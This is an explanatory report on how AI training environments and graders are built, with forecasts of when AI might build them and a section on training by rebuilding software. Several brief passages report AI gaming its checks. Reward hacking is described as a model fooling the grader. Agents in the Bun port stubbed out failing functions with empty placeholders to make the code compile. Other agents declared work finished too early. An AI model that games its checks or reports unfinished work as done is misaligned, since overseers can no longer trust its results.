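# Will AI systems build their own training environments?

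## What is a training environment, and how is one made today?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies now rely on this method to train agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or an application. The environment is where an agent acts during training. It may be a code repository, a copy of a shopping site, or an invented company with its own invoices and email. People build most environments today, with a lot of help from AI. Whether AI could do the whole job is still unknown, and the answer matters for how quickly AI systems improve and how well people can oversee their training.

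The need for environments is fairly recent. Language models first learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but no comparable stock of tasks existed for reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry analysis, says that developers have to build most of these tasks from scratch. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare the shortage to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. (They write for Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.) Live systems are a poor substitute, for reasons given in *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on synthetic applications. On a real banking or email site, every attempt writes to a real account, nobody can reset the site between attempts,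 and the screen doesn't show the system's true state.

### A pivot table, attempted eight times

A developer who wants an agent that is good with spreadsheets might train it in a working copy of Excel. This example comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the field for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026. The environment consists of the actions the agent can take, such as selecting a cell or typing a formula, and the software that responds to them. A task sets a goal in that environment and consists of a prompt and a grader. Here the prompt is a request for a pivot table of revenue by region (a table that groups the rows of a long list and totals each group), and the grader compares the agent's table with a reference solution. Other graders run software tests or have a second language model check the work against a rubric (a list of criteria). Many builders call the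 grader a verifier.

A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. An agent's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that the grader accepts, so an agent that succeeds in two of eight rollouts has a pass rate of 25%.

How do those scores change the model? Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic for one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization. The algorithm collects several rollouts from the same prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

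advantage = (score of the rollout − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

With two passes scored 1 and six failures scored 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. The score doesn't show which steps were right, but if the successful attempts tended to check for blank rows first, and doing so also helps on many other tasks, training strengthens that habit. When all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Because training uses only the score, it reinforces reward hacking, where the model fools the grader, as much as it reinforces honest work.

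Li and colleagues define an environment more formally, as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent can observe, and a reward function. In the spreadsheet case, the state is the whole workbook, and the observation is the part the agent can currently see. Their definition includes the reward in the environment, but commercial builders tend to keep the two separate because, according to Barber and Denain, one Excel clone might support hundreds of tasks, each with its own grader. Coding environments more often hold a single task, because preparing a repository is relatively cheap.

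The terms are not yet standardized, so claims about quantity are hard to compare. Pandya and colleagues call the application, its tasks and its grader together a "world". The data company Mercor uses "world" to mean the documents and messages inside the application. A company that advertises a thousand environments may have built a thousand programs, or a handful of programs with a thousand tasks in total.

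### Who builds them

Barber and Denain spoke with nine people by call and received written answers from nine more, drawn from environment startups, the large AI laboratories, and "neolabs", a loose name for newer model developers. The sample is small and anonymous, and many of the respondents sell environments for a living, but the trade is largely private and few better accounts exist. Barber and Denain identify four kinds of builder.

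Some startups build only training environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Newer startups have continued to raise money. Plato, founded in 2025, copies the software and routine tasks of jobs in customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn real jobs* that the company will use its latest funding to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations.

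Data vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled examples and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the vendors' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In one elaborate example, Turing has invented a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, whose imaginary staff have salaries, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation of Workers*.

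Product companies are the third group. Companies like Salesforce and Slack know the quirks of their own software better than outsiders who copy it, and some product companies also have records of real user requests. The last group is the model developers' own teams. One founder has recently seen "substantially more in-housing." Building in-house avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps the developer's training priorities secret. In some fields, most obviously AI research, the developer already employs the experts.

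The most widely repeated figure for spending comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The report doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money. Stanciuc reports a plan on the same scale from a supplier, the AI training firm micro1, which said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data from which to build practice environments. Some of the raw material comes from failed startups. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups are finding a second life*, describes a firm that winds up startups and has arranged nearly 100 sales of their email, Slack messages and code, for between $10,000 and $100,000 per company.

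### One task, one week

Mechanize, a firm of about 35 people, has published a description of its working week for prospective applicants. It covers one company and one kind of product, software engineering tasks, but it is more detailed than what most companies offer. One engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish, and a typical task takes about a week. The engineer writes little code directly. Coding agents implement the features, write the tests and read the records of other agents' attempts, while the engineer directs them and judges their work.

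The week starts with an idea for a task. Almost anything coding agents struggle with could work, but Mechanize finds it more efficient to identify a specific weakness in current models and design a task around it. New engineers' most common mistake is underestimating the agents, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. A good task is difficult in several ways at once. For example, an agent might have to question a simulated colleague at length to track down a subtle display bug.

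The next part is the grader, which Mechanize builds by combining ordinary software tests with a rubric that a language model applies. Tests are reliable, but the prompt must then specify every detail they check. A model with a rubric can accept many different solutions, but it may score the same work differently on different days.

Quality assurance takes the most time. The first version of a grader is rarely good enough. It may be inconsistent, unfair or wrong, or miss things it should check. Each repair means running agents on the task again, and those runs are long, so a few rounds can take days.

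Finally, the engineer samples many attempts and writes up why the best current models fail. The failures have to reflect something the model cannot do. In Mechanize's examples, a failure is useful if the agent settled an important design question alone when it should have asked the people affected, or if it ignored the conventions of the codebase. A failure is worthless if the grader required a particular parameter name that the agent had no way of knowing. In another bad case, the agent was instructed to push its work to the main branch. It pushed to the main branch of its own copy of the repository and got zero because the grader checked the original. The spreadsheet equivalent would be a grader that rejects a correct pivot table because it is on a new sheet, when the prompt didn't specify where to put it.

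### Six jobs under one name

"Building an environment" turns out to cover several jobs, which call for different abilities.

| Job | In the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the skill | Deciding that agents need practice at summarising messy sales data |
| Building the software | Writing the Excel clone and filling it with believable records |
| Writing tasks | Asking for revenue by region in words that have one fair reading |
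| Writing graders | Preparing the reference table and the rule for comparing it |
| Checking quality | Looking for good tables that the grader rejects and bad ones it accepts |
| Setting difficulty | Running current agents repeatedly and adjusting the task until some attempts succeed |

Of these, building the software is the part AI has taken over most. In Pandya and colleagues' pipeline, people write short "seeds" that describe scenarios, tasks and features. The system expands them into a specification, generates the whole application with its database, and then tests and repairs it. Repair is needed because, according to Pandya and colleagues, generated applications, tasks and graders all start out defective, and a fault in one spoils the measurement of the other two. A laboratory researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain complained that everyone generates buggy website clones and that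 many of the resulting environments are useless.

Setting the difficulty of tasks also suits automation, since much of it consists of running a model many times and counting successes. Difficulty is hard to judge by eye. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that in a calendar environment built by Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar, but about 40% when it described the same calendar in ordinary language, even though the software was identical.

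In a simple enough domain, an agent can already do nearly all the work of building an environment. NVIDIA describes a test in which a coding agent designed and built an environment for counting objects in images from scratch, then used it to train a small model, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. People set the goals and reviewed the milestones. However, each counting question has one right answer, so the grader is almost trivial.

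The most automated process recently described for turning realistic work into training environments comes from Browser Use, a company whose agents operate websites for its users. *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* (Yue) starts with several hundred million real requests, so the users have in effect chosen the skills. Staff spent twelve hours labelling 900 requests as suitable or unsuitable and recording their reasons. An AI agent then wrote and tested 21 versions of a prompt until a cheap model could imitate those judgements. The model matched 81% of the labels it had not seen. Another cheap model attempts the suitable tasks several times to measure their difficulty, and a stronger model tries the ones it never completes, to separate the hard from the impossible. Nine models then attempt each remaining task twice. An agent reads all eighteen attempts, checks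 facts on the live website and writes the grading rubric.

Compared with Mechanize's week, this method needs human judgement only for designing the pipeline and for one long day of labelling, rather than for every task. The agents work on real websites, so the company doesn't have to build clones, but it has to discard any task that would submit a form or buy something. Yue also reports that grading the same attempt again with the finished rubrics changes the verdict less than 1% of the time. This measures consistency, and a rubric can be consistently wrong. Checking for that takes separate work, which builders often do badly. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports an audit of three public collections of coding tasks in which nearly a third of the tasks accepted an incorrect fix.

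In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, divides the work between people and models differently. In his example of a legal environment, lawyers write a scenario from a case they worked on and outline the files and messages it would involve, and models help to fill in the documents. Lawyers also write the rubric, and reviewers, some of them AI agents, then compare its scores with a sample of attempts. Foody would let models produce much of the setting, but he argues that tasks and graders still need people, because a model cannot reliably list the mistakes it is prone to make. It might get half the criteria right, and that much noise makes the scores useless for training. He allows exceptions for mathematics, some coding and cyber-security tasks, and cases where a stronger model writes tasks for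 a weaker one.

Yue answers that a grader doesn't need to be smarter than the agent if it has more information, and eighteen attempts at one problem provide much more than a single attempt does. Neither Foody nor Yue is neutral. Foody's company sold 2.5 million hours of expert time in the second quarter, about the full-time work of 4,800 people, and Yue's produces environments by the automated route. They are also discussing different kinds of work. An agent can look up many facts about a website, but the quality of a legal memo is a matter of professional judgement, so AI could plausibly take over grading the first kind of work well before the second.

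## Who forecasts that AI will build these environments, and by when?

Few forecasters have said when AI will build its own training environments. Most write about the automation of AI research as a whole, which implicitly includes building environments. The most specific estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In a footnote in September 2025, he guessed that AI might be able to build high-quality environments mostly by itself in about three years.

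Forecasts that look far apart can also be about different levels of automation, of which there are roughly three. At the first, assistance, a person designs the task and decides whether it is good enough, while agents write the code and tests, as in Mechanize's working week. At the second, building to a specification, a person requests, say, fifty tasks on cleaning up messy sales data, and the system produces, tests and repairs them before the person looks at them. At the third, full automation, the system finds without being asked that the agent in training is bad at cleaning up messy sales data, builds the tasks, and checks that they teach the skill.

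These levels fit fairly well with the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to list everything AI researchers do and rate how far AI has automated each task. At 2, AI "assists". At 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At 5, it is autonomous. Building to a specification is roughly a 4 and full automation a 5. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, but other organizations have started using the scale.

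### What the builders expect

Companies that sell environments mostly forecast that AI will assist more with building them. Mechanize already uses AI to automate part of task creation, and its engineers are automating some of their quality assurance, the slowest part of their work. The company expects to automate more of task creation but gives no date or probability. It also expects that, as models improve, tasks will become complex enough to need a team of engineers instead of one.

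That second expectation complicates every forecast. An environment is useful only if current models find it hard, so building useful ones gets harder as models improve. By 2028, AI might well have learned to build the kind of environments used in 2026, but those could by then be too easy to teach the best models much.

Google may be buying Mechanize for close to $2 billion, according to a Business Insider report that host Dwarkesh Patel cites in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A buyer would be unlikely to pay that much if it expected AI to replace Mechanize's engineers within months, unless it wanted them for their skill at automating the work.

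Peter McIntyre is more doubtful about automation. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he describes human expertise as a severe limit on the work. His example is training models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Designing good attacks takes experienced red-teamers (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses), and they are in limited supply. Recording experts at work doesn't solve the problem, because the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. He says anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

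McIntyre says this could eventually change, but he gives no date. A company that sells expertise also has good reason to emphasize how scarce it is. Still, he and Foody sell different kinds of environment, and both think the hard part is the knowledge that experts have and models lack, rather than writing the software.

### A guess in a footnote

Greenblatt's forecast responds to an argument he had heard that AI would soon reach a critical level of ability, start producing good environments for itself, and set off a jump in progress. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he doubts that any such threshold exists. He argues that agents can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build high-quality ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. In September 2025, he thought agents would struggle to do the work mostly by themselves, and he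 saw no strong reason to expect that to change very soon.

In the footnote, Greenblatt then estimated what "mostly by themselves" would require, using the time horizon, a measure popularized by the research organization METR. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Greenblatt guessed that human engineers need around a few days to make a new class of high-quality environment, and put three question marks after the figure. An AI system would therefore need an 80% horizon of at least 24 hours, or three working days. He expected models to reach that "in maybe like 3 years", which would be around September 2028.

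He used "mostly autonomously" to mean that people make suggestions and AI carries them out. His date is therefore for AI that builds environments to a specification, and he expected AI assistance to bring substantial gains well before then. He also thought the necessary horizon would rise as the environments became more difficult, as Mechanize's remarks also imply.

Seven months later, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). One reason was that a run of models had beaten his expectations. Another was that agents did well on large software projects whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. On such projects, an agent can write tests, run them and keep fixing what fails, so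 a bad early decision rarely ruins the project. On two of them, agents did what looked to him like three to twelve months of useful human work. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse for other tasks.

Building environments to a specification would look much like this, including the weaknesses. The agents tended to decide they had finished before attempting the harder improvements, and he had to remind them of their priorities. He thought fifteen minutes of human advice every day or so would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. Agents did especially well at writing replacements for existing programs, a task some builders also use for training. He also found them quite good at autonomous hacking, so McIntyre's shortage of red-teamers may end sooner than shortages in fields where AI is weaker.

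Greenblatt put building an environment on a list of things that "might or might not" belong among these easily checked projects. His reasons were that it isn't very easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and that it is unclear how much harm a large number of flawed environments would do.

A defective environment can be harder to spot than a program that fails its tests, because an environment with a bad grader still runs and returns a score for every rollout. The coding tasks in Snowflake's audit that accepted incorrect fixes had this fault. An agent that can't detect the defect can't repair it, however long it works. The date could come sooner if training tolerates many flawed environments. AI then wouldn't have to get each one right, and a system with much less than 80% reliability could take over most of the work.

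Greenblatt also found that agents made poor choices in cases that weren't straightforward, or considered something good when it wasn't. He thought their judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability. An environment builder needs good judgment to tell whether an agent failed a task fairly.

By August 2026 he was more positive about environments in particular. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that environments were much better than in 2024, mainly because developers had learned which ones to make and how to structure them, and because they used "huge amounts of AI labor" to build them. He thought both mattered much more than hiring extra human experts. He said AI is pretty good at building environments, "given some sense of what the thing should be".

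This is a real change of tone from eleven months earlier, when he said that agents would struggle, but he offered no measurements and no new date for the footnote. A system can also be pretty good at a job while people check everything it produces. His description leaves people mostly with deciding what to build and judging whether it came out right.

Greenblatt also proposed a comparison that would test the claim. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, would build a complete post-training process (the stage after a model has learned from internet text, which includes reinforcement learning) using the best current methods, internet data and a tiny amount of help from experts. A rival process would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. Greenblatt expected the first to do quite well, though he said it was unclear whether a model could produce something more capable than itself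 this way. Patel, who believes that data from human experts underlies most recent progress, was skeptical, and neither cited a result that would settle the question.

### Forecasts for AI research as a whole

Several better-known forecasts are about the automation of all AI research. If AI did all of that work, it would presumably build the environments too, so these forecasts apply indirectly to the full automation of environment building.

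In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the most quoted forecast, *Automating AI Research*. It gives a probability of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. Clark thinks a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two. He doesn't forecast when AI will build training environments, which he mentions only to warn that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to solve one.

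The evidence in his essay closest to this subject is PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent must improve a small open model's score on a given benchmark. As of April 2026, the best agents reached 25% to 28%, while versions trained by the models' human developers reached 51%. In this test, people still choose the benchmark and provide the scoring.

Clark's 60% is about twice Greenblatt's figure for the same date, though the two define the event differently. In the April post from Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines full automation as the point where firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%, and he puts the chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%. In August he expected it around 2030 or 2031. Clark's employer sells the models whose progress he is predicting, but he says he reached his conclusion reluctantly and mainly from public benchmarks, so readers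 can check most of his evidence.

Neither figure translates directly into a date for when AI will build environments. AI could take over environment building well before the rest of research, which would make both forecasts too late. AI research could also become automated while people had still built most of the environments, if a model trained its successor on existing ones or discovered a way of learning that needs far fewer of them.

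The scenario *AI 2027* is more explicit about the order of events. In Transformer's summary of it and similar narratives, AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within a few months, it is generating synthetic data and learning environments for the next generation of models, which it uses to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Greenblatt instead expects AI to do more and more of the environment building for years before it automates research, which better fits the pipelines already in use at companies such as Microsoft and Browser Use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later pushed his timelines back by a few years and has since shortened them by 11 months.

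The large AI companies have published a lot about how much of their research AI now does, but very little of it concerns environments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides model development into engineering and research and makes no forecast about building training environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, makes no such forecast either. It announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into categories, and environment building would fit into "Build: code and datasets", but the company doesn't report on it separately.

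Also in September 2026, Anthropic released a prototype R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but is not fully autonomous in any area measured. The article gives no separate figure for environments, which could be well above or below 26%.

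These publications do contain evidence about one ability that full automation would require, which is choosing what to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents produced. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest what to do next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at this, but a system that picked the skills for its successor to learn would also need to match people when they choose well.

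Another Anthropic experiment looks more impressive but shows the same gap. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who had a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents didn't have to invent the task or its grader.

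### From three hours to twenty-four

Greenblatt's threshold can at least be compared with how fast AI has been improving. METR's 80% horizon stood at 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Getting from there to 24 hours takes about three doublings:

log₂(24 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 2.95

Anthropic estimates that the doubling time has recently fallen from about seven months to about four, and notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability as at 50%. At four months per doubling, models would reach 24 hours in about 12 months, in May 2027. At the older rate of 207 days per doubling, they would get there in about 20 months, in January 2028. Both dates are earlier than the September 2028 that Greenblatt's footnote implied.

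The 24-hour figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Greenblatt derived it from a guess about how long people take, and it may be too low. A Mechanize engineer spends about a week on a single task, even with coding agents writing nearly all the code. METR's horizons measure how long a skilled person would need without that help. If the agents make the engineer four times as fast, an assumption used only for illustration, the week represents about 160 hours of unaided work.

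| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from May 2026 | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Greenblatt's guess) | 3.0 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 3.7 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 160 hours (one week at four times the speed) | 5.7 | April 2028 | August 2029 |

Being wrong about the threshold by a factor of almost seven moves the date by only 11 months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. This is why forecasters find the method attractive despite its crude inputs. It works only if the trend continues and if horizons measure the right thing.

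METR found that Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Sixteen hours is about five times the 80% figure from May. If that ratio holds, a model with an 80% horizon of 24 hours would have a 50% horizon of more than 120 hours. To tell whether a model had reached that level, METR would need many much longer tasks, with human completion times for each. It may need them soon. According to Clark, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks it reasonable to expect AI systems to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026.

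The kind of task matters as much as the length. Epoch AI points out that METR's tests leave out much of what makes research hard. Fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. In April, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software projects than on METR's tests, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies.

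Environment building is hard to check, so it looks more like the internal tasks than the easily checked projects. If the discount for internal tasks also applies at 80% reliability, reaching a 24-hour horizon takes another 1 to 1.6 doublings. That moves the estimate to autumn 2027 at the faster rate and to the second half of 2028 at the slower one, which is close to Greenblatt's original guess. If environment building did belong with the easily checked projects, the 20-fold bonus would mean that AI systems had already reached a 24-hour horizon. But that bonus applies at 50% reliability, and Greenblatt expects the 90% horizon on those projects to be only hours or days at the end of 2026.

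OpenAI's records of real work are a useful check on all of these dates. OpenAI reports that among tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully for researchers over the previous six months, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. Some intervention is compatible with building to a specification, since people can still make suggestions along the way, but not with full automation. None of the dates in the table apply to full automation, because a time horizon measures how well a model completes a task that somebody else has already chosen and knows how to score.

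## Can agents be trained by rebuilding existing software?

An existing program can supply both a training task and the means of scoring it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, proposed producing enormous numbers of tasks this way. They named the method replication training and predicted that it would be the next paradigm in AI. An agent gets a detailed specification of a piece of software and writes its own version. The grader then compares that version with the original, called the reference implementation, and rewards the agent if the two behave identically.

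### Ten thousand years of practice

Language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from general text and then needed further training for each task. GPT-3 learned from far more text and could pick up many tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, because agents practise in a small number of hand-made environments and do much worse outside them.

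Barnett and colleagues want to train agents by having them rebuild existing software, which, like the text GPT-3 learned from, is already abundant online. The training would start with simple command-line tools that carry out obscure encryption algorithms, then move on to websites, professional software and games.

Their estimate of how much practice this would take starts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that learned from roughly 600,000 math problems. They assume that a person needs five minutes for each:

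600,000 problems × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years without a break

That stage of training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs). Leading developers were spending about a thousand times as much, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. To spend that much on reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts at each task, they would need a thousand times as many tasks:

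5.7 years × 1,000 ≈ 6,000 years

Barnett and colleagues round the 6,000 years to roughly 10,000 and consider only the order of magnitude reliable, since future developers might attempt each task more or less often. Doubling the attempts per task would halve the number of tasks needed. They compare the total with estimates of around 10,000 years of human effort for projects like Windows Server 2008 and the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The comparison is loose because the 6,000 years assume work around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, the same work would take one person about 25,000 years.

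### How to turn a program into a task

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, describe a pipeline that converts programs into tasks with little human work. They used it to make a benchmark of 200 tasks for comparing models, and they note that it could also generate training data. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, did the construction work:

1. The pipeline starts from an open-source project that produces a standalone program. Projects in languages such as C, Go and Rust are good candidates.
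2. The agent compiles the program from its source code.
3. It runs the program on many inputs and turns the results into tests. One test might check that a command prints a certain line or creates a certain file. The agent keeps track of which lines of source code have run, and writes more tests to reach the rest.
4. An automatic check flags weak tests, such as those that only check that the program exited normally, and the agent rewrites them. The pipeline then discards any test that the original doesn't pass every time, or that a dummy program passes.
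5. The pipeline copies the program and its documentation into a fresh container, an isolated workspace with no source code and no internet connection. File permissions allow a second agent to run the program but not to read the file.
6. The second agent studies the program by running it, then writes a replacement in any language. The grader runs the hidden tests on the replacement.

The 200 tasks have 248,853 tests between them. A person still has to design the pipeline, but using an existing program saves the environment builder several time-consuming jobs. The software is already written, and running it gives the expected result for every test. Mechanize's engineers spend much of their time finding graders that require something the agent had no way of knowing, such as a particular parameter name. In these tasks, the agent can discover any expected behavior by running the original program.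 When Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks, they found no test that used an option missing from the documentation.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, uses a similar design with 25 programs. Agents can see most of the tests, but the benchmark hides 34% on average. An agent that had seen every test could store the answers in a table instead of writing a working program. Submissions are scored on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass by writing a program that calls the original.

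Both benchmarks count a task as solved only if every test passes. In training, agents would often learn nothing under that rule, because every attempt at a hard program would get the same score. Rewarding the share of tests passed would fix this, but Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can mean the whole solution has a fundamental flaw.

### What 3,000 passed tests prove

Suppose an agent rebuilds a tool that prints the number of days between two dates. A script picks 3,000 random pairs of dates between 1900 and 2099, none of which the agent has seen, and the rebuilt tool matches the original on all of them. If the tool fails on a fraction p of such pairs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

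(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

With 95% confidence, then, the tool fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 pairs drawn in the same way. But suppose the original prints "same day" when the two dates are identical, and the copy prints 0. The period contains about 73,000 days, so a random pair has about a one in 73,000 chance of matching, and there is a 96% chance that none of the 3,000 tests includes a matching pair. Users might enter the same date twice quite often. The script also never picks dates before 1900, so the tests can't detect errors there.

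The ProgramBench agent writes tests to reach lines of code that haven't run yet, which finds more rare branches than random testing. In a sample of 100 projects, its tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On 12 projects with a dedicated set of tests for the program's overall behavior, the developers' tests did slightly better, at 66% to the agent's 62%. For FFmpeg, a large video-processing program, the agent's tests reached only 47% of the lines, so an agent rebuilding it could get the rest wrong without losing any reward.

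### What agents rebuilt in 2026

Besides the two benchmarks, two large projects show what agents can do when they have something to match. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

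| Project | What the agents had to work from | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | The program and its documentation | None of nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 95% of the tests on 3% of them | $3.81 per task for Opus 4.7 |
| MirrorCode | The program, its documentation and about two-thirds of the tests | Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line biology toolkit, in 14 hours | $251 for gotree |
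| C compiler | Public test suites, and the established compiler GCC for comparison | 100,000 lines that can compile the Linux kernel, in two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun | The full source code and its test suite | 535,496 lines of Zig ported in 11 days, with every test passing | About $165,000 |

Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but failed one involving a niche command for date annotations, so strictly they didn't solve the task. At launch in June, Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex programs. In his newsletter, Clark (2026) quotes Epoch AI and METR as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

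Part of the gap between the two benchmarks is probably due to effort. MirrorCode lets agents check their work against visible tests and gives them very large budgets. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. On ProgramBench, agents ended 98% of runs themselves, and the median run by GPT 5.4 used 17 commands.

The ProgramBench results were also out of date within a week. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced on May 12 that GPT-5.5 had fully solved a task, once in C and once in Python. Later scores for the strongest models can be misleading. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 intervened on every ProgramBench task, and such safeguards can pass the work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

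In the compiler and Bun projects, people did a lot of work that replication training would have to automate. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the environment around the agents. He found that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. At one point, all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug in compiling the Linux kernel. Carlini devised a test that relied on an existing compiler, GCC. It compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the bug had to involve the files in that selection, so different agents could fix different bugs.

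Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He noticed and changed the instructions. The agents could also read all of Bun's source code, so they didn't have to work out its behavior from the outside.

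Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and the Rust version passed all of them on six platforms. Sumner still lists 19 known regressions, or things that used to work but broke, all since fixed. One occurred because a debugging check contained code that the program needed. Zig runs that code in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so a web development feature broke for users while working normally in debug versions.

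The estimate that the port would have taken three engineers a year comes from Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic. It is easier to confirm that the port works well enough for daily use. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found evidence of the unreleased Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

### Does the practice help with anything else?

These results show that models can rebuild software, but not that training on this task makes them better at other work. Yang and colleagues trained no models, and there is little public evidence on the question. Developers seldom reveal which environments they use, so some may have tried replication training without publishing the results. A direct test would train two copies of one model with equal computation, one on rebuilding programs and the other on ordinary coding tasks. It would then compare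 them on work with nothing to copy, such as designing a feature from a customer's vague request.

Barnett and colleagues expect the training to transfer to other work because rebuilding software demands habits that current models lack. An agent has to read long instructions closely and follow them without error. It also has to notice its own mistakes and keep working through a task that might take a person a month, without settling for something that only looks finished. These habits would be useful in almost any long project.

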